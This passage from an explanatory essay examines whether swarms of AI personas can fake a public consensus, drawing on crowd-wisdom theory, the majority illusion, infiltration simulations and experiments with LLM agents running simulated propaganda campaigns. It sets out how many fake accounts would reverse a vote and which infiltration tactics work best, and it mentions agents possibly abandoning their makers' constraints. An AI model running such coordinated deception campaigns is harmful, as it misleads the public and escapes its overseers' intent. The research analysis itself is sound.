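| News articles, counting only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
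| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, one source cited four times raised confidence almost as much as four separate sources, and none of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. Participants could pick out the names of the sources afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain this. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants had said just beforehand that articles with separate sources are more believable, and they still didn't clearly apply this principle. But limiting the analysis to that half left only about 40 people in each condition, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of six points.

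People may also have a good reason to treat repeated use of one source as evidence. If four journalists independently choose to quote the same economist, perhaps she is the best one to ask. This is less plausible for the student essays, because students have little expertise, but Yousif and colleagues accept that readers might have thought the students had picked the most persuasive source.

The bear experiment concerned a question of fact, whether a student had seen the animal, and participants understood that four articles quoting one witness are worth little more than one article. People seem to discount repetition when they can see that every report depends on what one person saw, and to discount it much less when the question calls for interpretation, as most political questions do.

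Participants could discount the bear reports only because each article named its witness. A swarm hides the common source, so even a reader who reasons well about witnesses can't tell that the reports should be discounted. Four seemingly separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, the largest effect in the series. If the consultant in the swimming pool story had several personas each claim to have seen the mould, careful readers would have good reason to believe them.

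## Why does a crowd judge worse when its voices are not independent?

A resident who counts one operator as ten neighbours forms one mistaken belief. In their essay, Marcus and colleagues make a larger claim about the judgement of the public as a whole. They write that the wisdom of crowds "works only if the crowd is made of distinct individuals". In the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues write instead that it "depends critically on independence between judgments". These conditions differ because distinct individuals can still influence one another a great deal, and in some experiments their combined judgement improves when they do.

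### An ox and a jury

In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton went to a cattle fair where visitors competed to guess the slaughtered weight of an ox, submitting their guesses in writing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the median guess came within 0.8 per cent of the true weight.

Crowds can do this because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. For a crowd that takes the average of its guesses, an identity called the diversity prediction theorem says exactly how much they cancel:

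(crowd's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each guess's distance from the crowd's guess)²

Suppose a jar holds 100 beans and four people guess 70, 90, 130 and 150. Their average is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors average 1,100. The difference of 1,000 is the average squared distance of the guesses from 110. If the other three had copied the person who guessed 150, every guess would equal the crowd's average, so this difference would be zero and the crowd would be exactly as wrong as that person.

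The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out a similar result for yes-or-no questions in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group choosing by vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half (competence), and that knowing whether one voter is right does not help predict whether another is (independence). The chance of a correct majority then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, a group of 11 chooses correctly 63 per cent of the time, a group of 101 about 84 per cent, and a group of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent.

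No real electorate meets the second assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters may not be independent even if they don't affect one another. People who have never met and who vote in secret will still make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading report, or if they learned to think about the subject in the same way.

Dietrich (2008) argues that the two assumptions are never justified together. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including their evidence. But when that shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia also sets out a repaired version of the theorem, which assumes only that voters face helpful evidence more often than misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy has a ceiling, roughly equal to how often the shared evidence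 points to the truth. If it does so nine times in ten, even a vast electorate will be right only about nine times in ten. A swarm that many people read and believe adds misleading shared evidence, which lowers that ceiling however many people vote.

### What a thousand correlated voices are worth

Statisticians measure how far people err together by the correlation between their errors, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same error. If n people make equally scattered estimates with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

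n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from how averaging reduces variance, the usual measure of scatter. The average of m independent estimates has 1/m of the variance of a single estimate. For n correlated estimates, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting these two fractions equal and solving for m gives the formula.

A crowd of 1,000 people is worth about 91 independent people if the correlation is 0.01, and about 10 if it is 0.1. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million people are worth only about 10.

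A little copying is enough to produce correlations this small. In one classic model that the encyclopedia describes, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as everyone else, two voters who each copy him a tenth of the time have a correlation of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Copying him slightly less than a third of the time raises it to 0.1. The conversion is only rough for majority votes, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy the crowd loses. If each person is right 55 per cent of the time, 91 independent voters reach the correct majority about 83 per cent of the time, while about ten do so little more than 60 per cent of the time.

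This supports the essay, but residents of the same town already read the same newspaper and listen to the same parties, so a thousand of them may be equivalent to only ten independent people before any bot arrives. If a swarm then doubled the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2, they would be equivalent to five. That loss is real but much smaller than the essay's phrase "that independence collapses" suggests.

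### Fakes that all push the same way

Correlation between voices makes a crowd's verdict erratic, but it doesn't favour either side. The formula doesn't account for a swarm operator who wants a particular verdict.

Suppose 1,000 honest residents judge independently whether the council's contractor overcharges, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. On average, 550 will be right and 450 wrong, a margin of 100. If an operator adds 101 fake accounts to the wrong side, it wins by 551 to 550, though only 9 per cent of all the accounts are fake. The honest margin typically varies by about 30 in either direction by chance, so the operator would need about 160 fake accounts to be nearly sure of reversing it.

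A larger town would need proportionately more fakes, about 1,000 for 10,000 residents, but each persona costs only pennies, so size may offer little protection. Closely balanced questions take far fewer fakes to reverse. If the residents of a town of 1,000 are right only 51 per cent of the time, the expected margin is 20, and 21 fakes are enough to overturn it.

The fakes count directly in a web poll or an online petition, but they can't vote in an election, so they can change its result only by changing real people's minds. At least 51 of the 550 residents who were right would have to switch. Suppose everyone in the town adopts the apparent majority view one time in ten and otherwise judges as before. If the operator has made the wrong answer look popular, each resident's chance of being right falls from 55 per cent to 49.5 per cent (0.9 × 55). When that chance is below one half, Condorcet's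 theorem implies that a larger electorate is more likely to choose wrongly.

On that single question, the operator has damaged the voters' competence more than their independence, because each resident still decides separately whether to follow the side the operator picked. The importance of independence becomes clear over many questions. If operators are on the right side half the time, residents are right 59.5 per cent of the time on those questions and 49.5 per cent on the rest. Their average is 54.5 per cent, hardly worse than before. But a very large electorate, which would have been right almost every time, is now right only when the operator is. A hidden common source can therefore greatly harm the public's judgement while barely affecting any one person's accuracy.

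All of this depends on how many people follow a faked majority. Helen Marsh appeared to be losing online, but only 30 of her supporters changed their minds. A tie among the residents who posted would have required 60 to switch, so she would still have won the vote among them.

### When people see one another's guesses

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known experimental support for the independence claim. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between answers, they saw either the group's average, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing.

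When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much less diverse, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range of guesses, which is unhelpful to anyone asking the group for advice. Meanwhile, the students grew more confident. Frank Schweitzer, one of the researchers, is also one of the *Science* article's 22 authors, although the article cites no study for its sentence about independence.

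The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. If diversity falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the diversity prediction theorem implies that the average individual squared error must also have fallen. Suppose the four people with the jar of beans learn that their average is 110 and each moves halfway towards it. Their guesses become 90, 100, 120 and 130. The crowd's answer is still 110, but the average individual squared error has dropped from 1,100 to 350. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual errors had fallen.

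Lorenz and colleagues also mention in a footnote that the crowd's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. They attribute this to their choice of questions. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the average pulled people up towards the truth. On the murder question, the true figure was 198 and the average first guess was 838. The crowd was "wise" only by the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of huge guesses and came to 174. The ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21 per cent of cases. So even without social influence, a crowd's wisdom can depend on the method used to combine its answers.

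*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) treats the Zurich result as surprising, since an earlier study had found that people became more accurate after seeing others' arguments or statistics about their estimates. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment that gave clearer evidence. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Most participants joined networks of 40. They guessed once alone, then twice more after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised ones a randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.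 A control group revised its guesses without seeing anyone else's.

The spread of guesses fell by 43 per cent in the decentralised networks and 42 per cent in the centralised ones. The table shows how the error of the group's combined guess changed.

| Group | Error of the average | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | down 10% | down 12% |
| Centralised, central person's guess pulling towards the truth | down 43% | down 48% |
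| Centralised, central person's guess pulling away from it | up 19% | up 32% |
| Control group | no significant change | no significant change |

The people in the decentralised networks lost much of their independence and judged better as a group. Becker explains this with a simple model in which each person's new guess is a weighted average of their own last guess and their neighbours'. People who started close to the truth revised less, so they influenced the others more than the others influenced them. Becker also calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect improvements of this size.

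This mechanism works only if stubborn people tend to know more, but an operator can make a persona that never changes its answer, even when that answer has no basis. Suppose nine honest people have an average guess of 100, and a tenth participant, controlled by an operator, insists on 200. If each honest person gives equal weight to their own guess and to the average of the other nine, the honest people's average reaches 111 after two rounds and 168 after twenty, and it keeps rising towards 200. Real people would probably discount such an odd guess, and few discussions last twenty rounds. Still, the experiment is reassuring only about honest people who influence one another, and it provides no evidence about a crowd that has been infiltrated.

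*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralisation the key property of a network for the wisdom of crowds. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that no kind of network is best for every question. When a few people guess wildly high, they pull up the simple average. Giving one person extra influence can then help, because that person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. This argument assumes that anyone is equally likely to end up in the central position. The assumption fails if an operator works to put a persona there or to win over the person who already holds it.

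In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, exchanging information made people more accurate even when everyone in their group supported the same party. But these participants wanted to be right, and Becker, who worked on the study, says in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that more research is needed on groups whose members want to stir up controversy.

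Discussing estimates may improve a crowd's accuracy more than only seeing them. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI models looked at photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. They became more accurate after seeing one another's answers and much more accurate after discussing them, which matches earlier results with people.

Taken literally, then, the claim that crowd wisdom depends critically on independence is too strong. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) gives a better rule: influence helps a crowd when it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity. This follows from the diversity prediction theorem. The essay's wording about "distinct individuals" is easier to defend, because Becker's participants were still distinct individuals who each contributed their own first guess, whereas four hundred personas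 contribute at most what their operator knows.

The same point explains why deliberation can improve a crowd's judgment and a swarm can damage it, although both make people think more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when residents talk honestly, they share their sources, so each judges from a wider range of information. Residents who spend an evening talking with a swarm's thirty personas have added only one source, although they seem to have consulted thirty.

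### Does politics have right answers?

Much of politics has no answer as definite as the number of beans in a jar. Critics have attacked jury theorems on this ground since the political scientist Duncan Black revived Condorcet's work in 1958. Black rejected the idea that an election has a correct result. The philosopher David Estlund thinks democracies tend to make good decisions, but calls Condorcet's theorem "too shaky a basis" for saying so. Others, including Hélène Landemore, Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, treat jury theorems as a central part of the case for democracy.

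The disagreement is easier to judge if we separate the three kinds of question that an election for mayor combines. The first is a matter of record, such as whether Helen Marsh missed eleven meetings. The second is a factual question that residents could get wrong, such as whether her parking charges reduced traffic. A crowd might well judge this better than most of its members. The third is a question of values, such as whether quieter streets are worth paying more to park. Some philosophers think questions of values have correct answers too, and a jury theorem requires only that the answer exist before the vote and not depend on how people vote. Someone who thinks these questions are matters of taste will consider the theorem irrelevant to such questions. It isn't even clear whether voters are supposed to choose the person who would be best for the town or the one who would best satisfy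 its residents.

One variant of the theorem assumes that each voter judges which option is better for them personally, and is right more often than not. It doesn't require a single right answer for everyone. A majority vote then tends to find the option that is better for most people, even though nobody was looking for it. A faked majority should do less damage in this case, because a commuter who parks in town every day learns little about her own interests from what the neighbours think. It could still mislead her if the personas claimed to be commuters too. The variant also ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose.

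Even when values decide the matter, how many people hold each view is a factual question, and residents need a fair idea of the answer in order to bargain. If the swimming club wrongly believes that most of the town wants to sell the pool, it may settle for a discount at the pool in the next town instead of fighting the sale. Its members would then have given up a pool they might have kept, even though no one had misled them about what is good or what they want. The wisdom of crowds applies awkwardly to this question because the crowd is estimating its own opinions.

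### What a faked majority damages

On the epistemic view of democracy, majority decisions deserve respect because many people deciding together tend to find better answers than a few would. A faked majority is therefore harmful to the extent that it makes decisions worse. It does no damage if nobody believes the personas, and it may even do good if they happen to support the right answer, as it did when the residents who followed the operator were right 59.5 per cent of the time. A defender of the epistemic view can reply that the town gains only by luck, because its decisions now depend on whether one unaccountable person is right. Residents can't check that person's record because they don't know anyone is steering them.

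A second view, based on fair participation, holds that people who must live under a decision are entitled to an equal opportunity to influence it, whether or not they are likely to be right. On this view, the consultant has wronged the residents even if Marsh would have been a terrible mayor, because 600 people had one voice each and the consultant had 400. The consultant can also wrong them without changing any votes. Councillors read the town's online groups too, and one who drops a proposal because of the uproar there has responded to the consultant instead of the constituents.

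This view's weakness is that opportunities were never equal. A newspaper owner or a rich donor has far more influence than a bus driver, yet few people conclude from this that the town's elections are fraudulent. Explaining why a swarm is worse also requires the point about the party leaflets, that residents can allow for influence they can see.

Marcus and colleagues argue mainly in epistemic terms. But in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues prefer a policy of checking who runs the accounts rather than whether their posts are true, and that policy is easier to defend on grounds of fairness. Under it, a platform would remove the 400 personas even if they were right about Helen Marsh.

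## How can a minority of fake accounts look like a majority?

In the story of Helen Marsh, the consultant's 400 personas outnumbered the 360 residents who posted in her favour. An operator may not need that many, because people judge the general mood from the accounts they see, and a few accounts that nearly everybody follows can make up most of what they see.

### The majority illusion

A minority can look like a majority even when every account is real and nobody lies. Suppose that 15 people on one street use the same app, and three of them want the council to ban cars from the street. These three are well known locally, so each of the other 12 follows all three, plus two quieter neighbours who don't want the ban. Each of the 12 therefore sees 60 per cent support among the five people they follow, but the true figure is three in 15, or 20 per cent.

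Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016) named this effect in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*. Their smallest example has 14 people, three of whom hold a view. In one arrangement, all the others find that at least half of their contacts hold it. If a different three people hold the view and every connection stays the same, nobody finds this. An appendix to their preprint, *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015), gives the reason as a formula. Put in terms of followers, it is:

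apparent share = true share × (average followers of those who hold the view ÷ average followers of everyone)

On the street, the three supporters have 12 followers each, three times the average of four for all 15 accounts. They are therefore 20 per cent of the accounts but receive 60 per cent of the follows. The illusion would be rare if the supporters were no more popular than the other accounts. If each of the 12 followers had picked five accounts at random, each would have had a less than 3 per cent chance of picking all three supporters.

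According to *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks*, the illusion also grows when the followers of popular accounts follow few others. A resident who followed everyone on the street would see three supporters among 14 accounts, or 21 per cent, which is very close to the true share.

Lerman and colleagues also generated networks of 10,000 accounts in which 5 per cent held a view. In the most unequal networks, where a few accounts had very many contacts, 60 to 80 per cent of accounts could have mostly contacts who held the view, provided that the best-connected accounts held it. They then tested real networks, including Twitter, links between political blogs, and emails at the energy company Enron. With 20 per cent holding the view, as many as 60 to 70 per cent of members could see a majority in favour. The effect also occurs in small groups. *Strong Friendship Paradox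 in Social Networks* (2024) describes a karate club with 34 members in which, if eight people held a view, 24 others could see at least half of their friends holding it.

The connections in these examples are real, but the researchers chose who would hold the view, and Lerman and colleagues used a computer to move it towards the best-connected members. Their results show that a large illusion is possible in real networks, but not how often one occurs. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) reviews proofs that checking whether a network could put a given share of its members under the illusion is, in general, computationally intractable.

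The majority illusion makes a real minority look larger than it is, but an operator can create the same effect with no real supporters. If the three popular accounts on the street were personas, each of the 12 residents would still see 60 per cent support for the ban, even though none of them wanted it. The operator would, however, have the difficult task of getting 12 people to follow each persona.

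Lerman and colleagues use a threshold model to link the illusion to the spread of behaviour. In this model, a person adopts a view once a certain fraction of their contacts hold it. With a threshold of one half, all 12 residents would start supporting the ban at the same moment. If the platform then deleted the three personas, each resident would still see two neighbours in favour, and the consensus would now be real. Real people are less mechanical. For example, participants in the experiments that Weizsäcker pooled wanted considerably more evidence before they gave up their own view.

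### What AI adds

Schroeder and colleagues list five advances that they think matter for influence operations: coordination, community mapping, human-like variety, self-optimisation and constant presence. Some of these make agreement look genuine, while others mostly help an operator reach more people, which would be just as useful for advertising or spreading ordinary lies.

Personas have to coordinate on a position before they can seem to agree. Schroeder and colleagues imagine one adversary running thousands of personas, each adapting locally and checking in periodically with a central node. They add that such agents might develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their makers gave them. For this they cite an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, in which AI agents had to agree on a letter of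 the alphabet.

Human-like variety probably matters most, although the *Science* article presents it mainly as a way to evade detection. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on detectors that look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Operators have to avoid that similarity, but the research doesn't show that AI agents succeed in doing so. Variety also helps convince readers. The thirty personas in the swimming pool story are convincing because the bus driver and the mother don't sound alike. The article offers some support for this effect on readers, as its opening paragraph cites two studies for the claim that AI can produce falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans.

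Community mapping means finding out who is connected to whom and which groups are receptive, then winning followers there. This mostly extends reach, but the formula for the majority illusion shows how reach can turn into apparent agreement. Planting the same view in groups that rarely agree also makes support look bipartisan. Schroeder and colleagues claim that the process can work across a whole network without central control, citing a simulation by Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, and a 2017 study by Shirado and Christakis.

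Self-optimising agents improve their reach and persuasion by trying many versions of a message and repeating the ones that get a response. This is how mould replaced taxes in the argument about the pool. A single account selling shoes could do the same. Schroeder and colleagues cite no evidence for this advance and say only that swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing".

Fake accounts that stay constantly active in a community can influence it over a long period. Proponents of the argument cite a 2023 paper by Brinkmann and colleagues for the idea that lasting influence can change a community's language, symbols and identity. Constant activity also makes faked agreement slightly more convincing, because a persona that has spent months discussing roadworks is easier to mistake for a neighbour.

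### A simulation of infiltration

Truong and colleagues, who include Filippo Menczer, took 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017, with about 1.8 million follow links among them, and added a network of about 500 fake accounts. All the accounts in the data had shared political news, including at least one link to a low-quality source. The simulation then ran as follows:

1. At each step, a simulated user posts a new message or reshares one of the 15 most recent messages in their feed.
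2. The user is more likely to reshare a message that is appealing, recent and popular with the accounts they follow.
3. Every message has a quality score from 0 to 1. The fake accounts post only messages that score 0.
4. When the average quality in real users' feeds settles down, the researchers compare it with the average in the same network without fakes.

The study tested three main tactics. Infiltration means getting real users to follow the fake accounts, flooding means posting fake messages repeatedly so they look more popular, and deception means making the messages irresistible.

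| Tactic at its strongest setting | Average quality, compared with no fakes |
|---|---|
| Infiltration | less than 50% |
| Flooding | less than 70% |
| Deception | about 70% |
| Infiltration plus either of the others | 40% |
| All three together | 30% |

In the strongest infiltration setting, each real user had a 10 per cent chance of following each fake account. With 500 fakes, the average user followed 50 of them and about 180 real accounts, so more than a fifth of the accounts they followed were fake. The researchers chose the 10 per cent figure themselves, so their simulation doesn't test whether AI agents could win that many followers with tailored appeals, as the *Science* article suggests.

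The comparison between tactics also depends on the levels the researchers chose for each one. They tested flooding and deception with infiltration at 1 per cent, or about five fakes per user, and didn't estimate the cost of any tactic. An operator with a limited budget might get more from flooding than from a long effort to attract followers.

The biggest gap for the argument about synthetic consensus is that the simulation did not measure agreement. Truong and colleagues write that they explored only the capacity to suppress the quality of information, not to "drive consensus to a particular opinion". In the article that Stuff republished, Menczer describes infiltration as by far the most effective tactic and then says that swarms inside a group can create an illusion of broad agreement. The majority illusion makes that plausible, but the simulation did not test it, because the simulated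 users had no opinions to misjudge. A measure of information quality would also miss a campaign like the one about the swimming pool, whose posts about mould could be accurate.

One result counts against Schroeder's suggestion that an operator might concentrate on a single well-connected person. When the fakes targeted popular users as followers, the average quality of messages fell less than when they attracted followers at random. The popular users' feeds filled with poor messages, which competed to be reshared, and most other people's feeds stayed cleaner. So random targeting works better for an operator who wants to affect the whole community. This is compatible with the majority illusion, which depends on how many people follow a persona, not how popular those followers are.

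### A quarter of the group

The simulation shows what people see when their behaviour is held fixed. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied whether a determined minority can change what real people do. The researchers recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members formed random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. Helpers working for the researchers then began to use a different name and kept using it whatever their partners typed.

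In the five groups where helpers made up less than 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the other players, on average, were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, where helpers made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In one case, a single extra helper was enough to make the new name spread.

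A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each player remembers the last 12 rounds and chooses whichever name was more common in them. If 15 per cent of the group are helpers, the chance that a player met helpers in seven or more of those rounds is only about one in 1,500. At 25 per cent it is about one in 70. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everybody else, so beyond a certain point switching leads to more switching. In the researchers' version of this model, the tipping point for large groups is 24.3 per cent, and it is lower if players have shorter memories.

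Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Ashery and colleagues review earlier work and report that the critical share in theoretical models ranges from 10 to 40 per cent. Some studies of real changes in language and social behaviour suggest that 0.3 per cent can be enough, while estimates for the position of women in corporate leadership run from 30 to 40 per cent.

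### Do opinions tip like names?

Schroeder and colleagues cite the naming experiment when they write that swarms may tip norms into action and so speed up antidemocratic behaviour. But the players had no reason to care which name won. They only wanted to match the next partner, and they lost money if they held out. A resident who wants to keep the swimming pool gets no reward for agreeing with a stranger who wants to sell it, and she loses the pool if her side gives in.

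The personas against Helen Marsh made up 40 per cent of the accounts posting about the race. If people changed their opinions about a mayor the way they change their names for a face, nearly all her supporters would have deserted her. But even Asch's students, who faced a unanimous majority, usually resisted it.

The groups were also set up so that any player could meet any other, as Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary materials. On a real platform, people choose many of their contacts, so a swarm would have to account for about a quarter of a person's relevant encounters. A quarter of the platform's accounts might be too few if people ignored them, or far more than necessary if everyone followed them.

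Real people may also be attached to what they already think. When Centola and colleagues gave the players in their model a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger. But some voters will not change their minds, and they are in effect a committed minority for the other side. The experiment had no such group. With stubborn people on both sides, a community might stay divided.

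The result transfers better to conventions about public behaviour, where people do want to match one another. These include which words and hashtags people use, how rude they can be, and which views they can express without embarrassment. Centola and colleagues suggest applying it to standards of civility on Facebook and the acceptability of bullying among teenagers. They also mention covert government efforts to shift the tone of online discussion. A swarm that changed what people felt able to say would resemble the one that silenced 60 of Marsh's supporters.

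### Agreement among the agents

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar naming game with AI agents instead of people. In the main version, 24 agents met in random pairs and chose from ten letters, scoring points for a match and losing them for a mismatch. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four language models, every group had agreed on a letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

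The groups favoured some letters over others, even when agents had shown no preference at the start. Once a group had settled on a letter, a committed minority could overturn it, but how large that minority had to be depended on the letter and the model. An operator therefore couldn't rely on a fixed threshold of 25 per cent, even among AI agents.

Critics objected that such results are indistinguishable from data leakage, in which a model repeats what it read during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to that objection. The dispute matters for theories about AI societies, but much less for a swarm operator, who needs the agents to coordinate, however they learned to do it.

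A 2026 study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, described in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), removed the reward for agreeing. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds. Most models tended to pick the more popular option, so a small lead could grow until everyone agreed. Groups running on Llama 3 70B could reach consensus with up to about 30 agents, and groups running on GPT-4o with up to about 80. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it even with 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

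De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks. This ingredient could even hinder a swarm, because if agents drift towards whatever most others say, a persona sent to argue for selling the pool might start agreeing with the residents who want to keep it. The operator's instructions might prevent this, but the experiment didn't test that because it gave the agents no side to defend.

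In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, all played by AI. They based the ordinary users on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. In one setting they knew only this goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they also met regularly to propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

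The campaign agents only needed to know who their teammates were to produce most of the coordination. With that knowledge, the share of their reposts that went to teammates rose from 82 per cent to 96 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when they also planned together. The agents were treating their own side's activity as social proof. One explained that it wanted to repost a message because it had "already gained engagement from several teammates".

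The effect on the ordinary users was smaller. Their average number of reposts per campaign message rose from 0.75 to 1.02 when the agents knew their teammates, and to 1.19 when the agents planned together. The number of comments stayed about the same, and the audience didn't become more diverse. Sympathetic users picked up the hashtag quickly, and opponents took longer. Orlando and colleagues point out that using the hashtag doesn't necessarily mean supporting the campaign.

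These agents were also poor at seeming independent. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between their posts was about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. They constantly reposted one another, a pattern that existing detectors check for. The study supports the claim that AI agents can coordinate, but it also suggests that coordination can reduce the variety that makes a faked consensus convincing. Better instructions might prevent this, though the researchers didn't test that.

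USC Viterbi's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), adds "Without Human Direction" to that title. The agents worked out their tactics without human help, but people had told them to run the campaign. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stresses in the same announcement that the campaign was only a simulation.

### What the simulations leave out

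Schroeder and colleagues think simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave, because defenders can't inspect an attacker's system. But the simulations so far omit much of what determines whether people would mistake a few accounts for a majority.

These models lack a realistic recommendation system. Orlando and colleagues include a simple one, and Truong and colleagues rank messages by appeal, popularity and age. Commercial platforms also personalise feeds and increasingly show posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. This weakens the link between having followers and being seen, which both the majority illusion and the infiltration result depend on. Personas could therefore reach far more or far fewer people than their follower counts suggest.

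The other omitted factors would more often work against the operator. On the street where three personas make a car ban look 60 per cent popular, if moderators delete two of them, each resident sees one supporter among three accounts. Even with all three personas active, apparent support falls to three in ten if each resident also talks offline to five neighbours who oppose the ban and don't use the app.

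An opposing campaign would have a more mixed effect. Suppose a rival operator gets every resident to follow three personas who oppose the ban. Support among the accounts each resident sees then falls to three in eight, which removes the false majority, but six of those eight accounts are now fake.

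## Do people follow majorities made of AI agents?

Researchers have recently put people into chats, games and feeds with AI agents to test whether people conform to a majority made up of those agents, which simulations can't show.

A supporter of Helen Marsh who reads what the 400 personas have written might "give way" in several senses. She might revise her estimate of how many neighbours oppose Marsh. She might change what she says in front of them, by joining in or going quiet. Or she might change her own mind and still hold the new view when she votes weeks later. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the 60 supporters who fell silent still preferred Marsh.

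### Three agents against one person

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States chat with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed a factual statement (the "informative" task) and a question of values, such as a policy preference (the "normative" task). Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds.

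In one group, all three agents argued against the participant throughout. In a second, one agent disagreed and two took the participant's side. The third group began the same way, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. The table gives average changes over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. A minus sign means that people moved away from the opposing view.

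| Task | Agents opposing the participant | Opinion change in either direction | Net change towards the opposing view | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Three | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| Facts | One | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Facts | One, growing to three | 18 | 3 | 20 |
| Values | Three | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Values | One | 11 | −2 | 8 |
| Values | One, growing to three | 11 | −5 | 9 |

Lee and Lee emphasise that a united majority changed opinions on factual statements by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more, depending on the round, than in the group where opposition grew. This measure counts people who hardened their views as well as people who gave way. The net movement towards the agents was about the same with one opponent as with three. Across both tasks, the majority's additional effect in its own direction was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). On values, which are more like most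 political questions, opinions hardly moved towards the agents.

Two of the groups had exactly the same treatment in the first round, one opponent and two supporters, yet the model's estimates of their average change on factual statements after that round were 19 and 11 points. The estimate for the group facing three opponents was 21. A gap of eight points can evidently arise by chance in a study of this size. There was also no group without agents, so someone who simply reconsidered an extreme first answer would appear to have been influenced by the agents.

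People's confidence on factual statements rose most when opposition grew during the chat. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. If so, an operator could benefit from having personas appear to change their minds one by one. However, the people who saw opposition grow barely moved towards the agents' position, so many may have become more confident in what they already thought.

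Of the 41 people who faced a united majority on a factual statement, ten moved steadily towards the majority's view, seven hardened their own and 24 went back and forth. In their written comments, participants often took repetitive or scripted agents for a coordinated bloc and resisted them. So at least some people consider whether the agents are independent, which gives an operator good reason to make the personas sound different from one another.

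### The same arguments from more agents

A majority usually brings more arguments as well as more voices. Song, Tan and colleagues separated the two in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) by giving 93 people the same set of arguments from one, three or five agents. The topics were self-driving cars and violent video games, and participants knew they were talking to AI.

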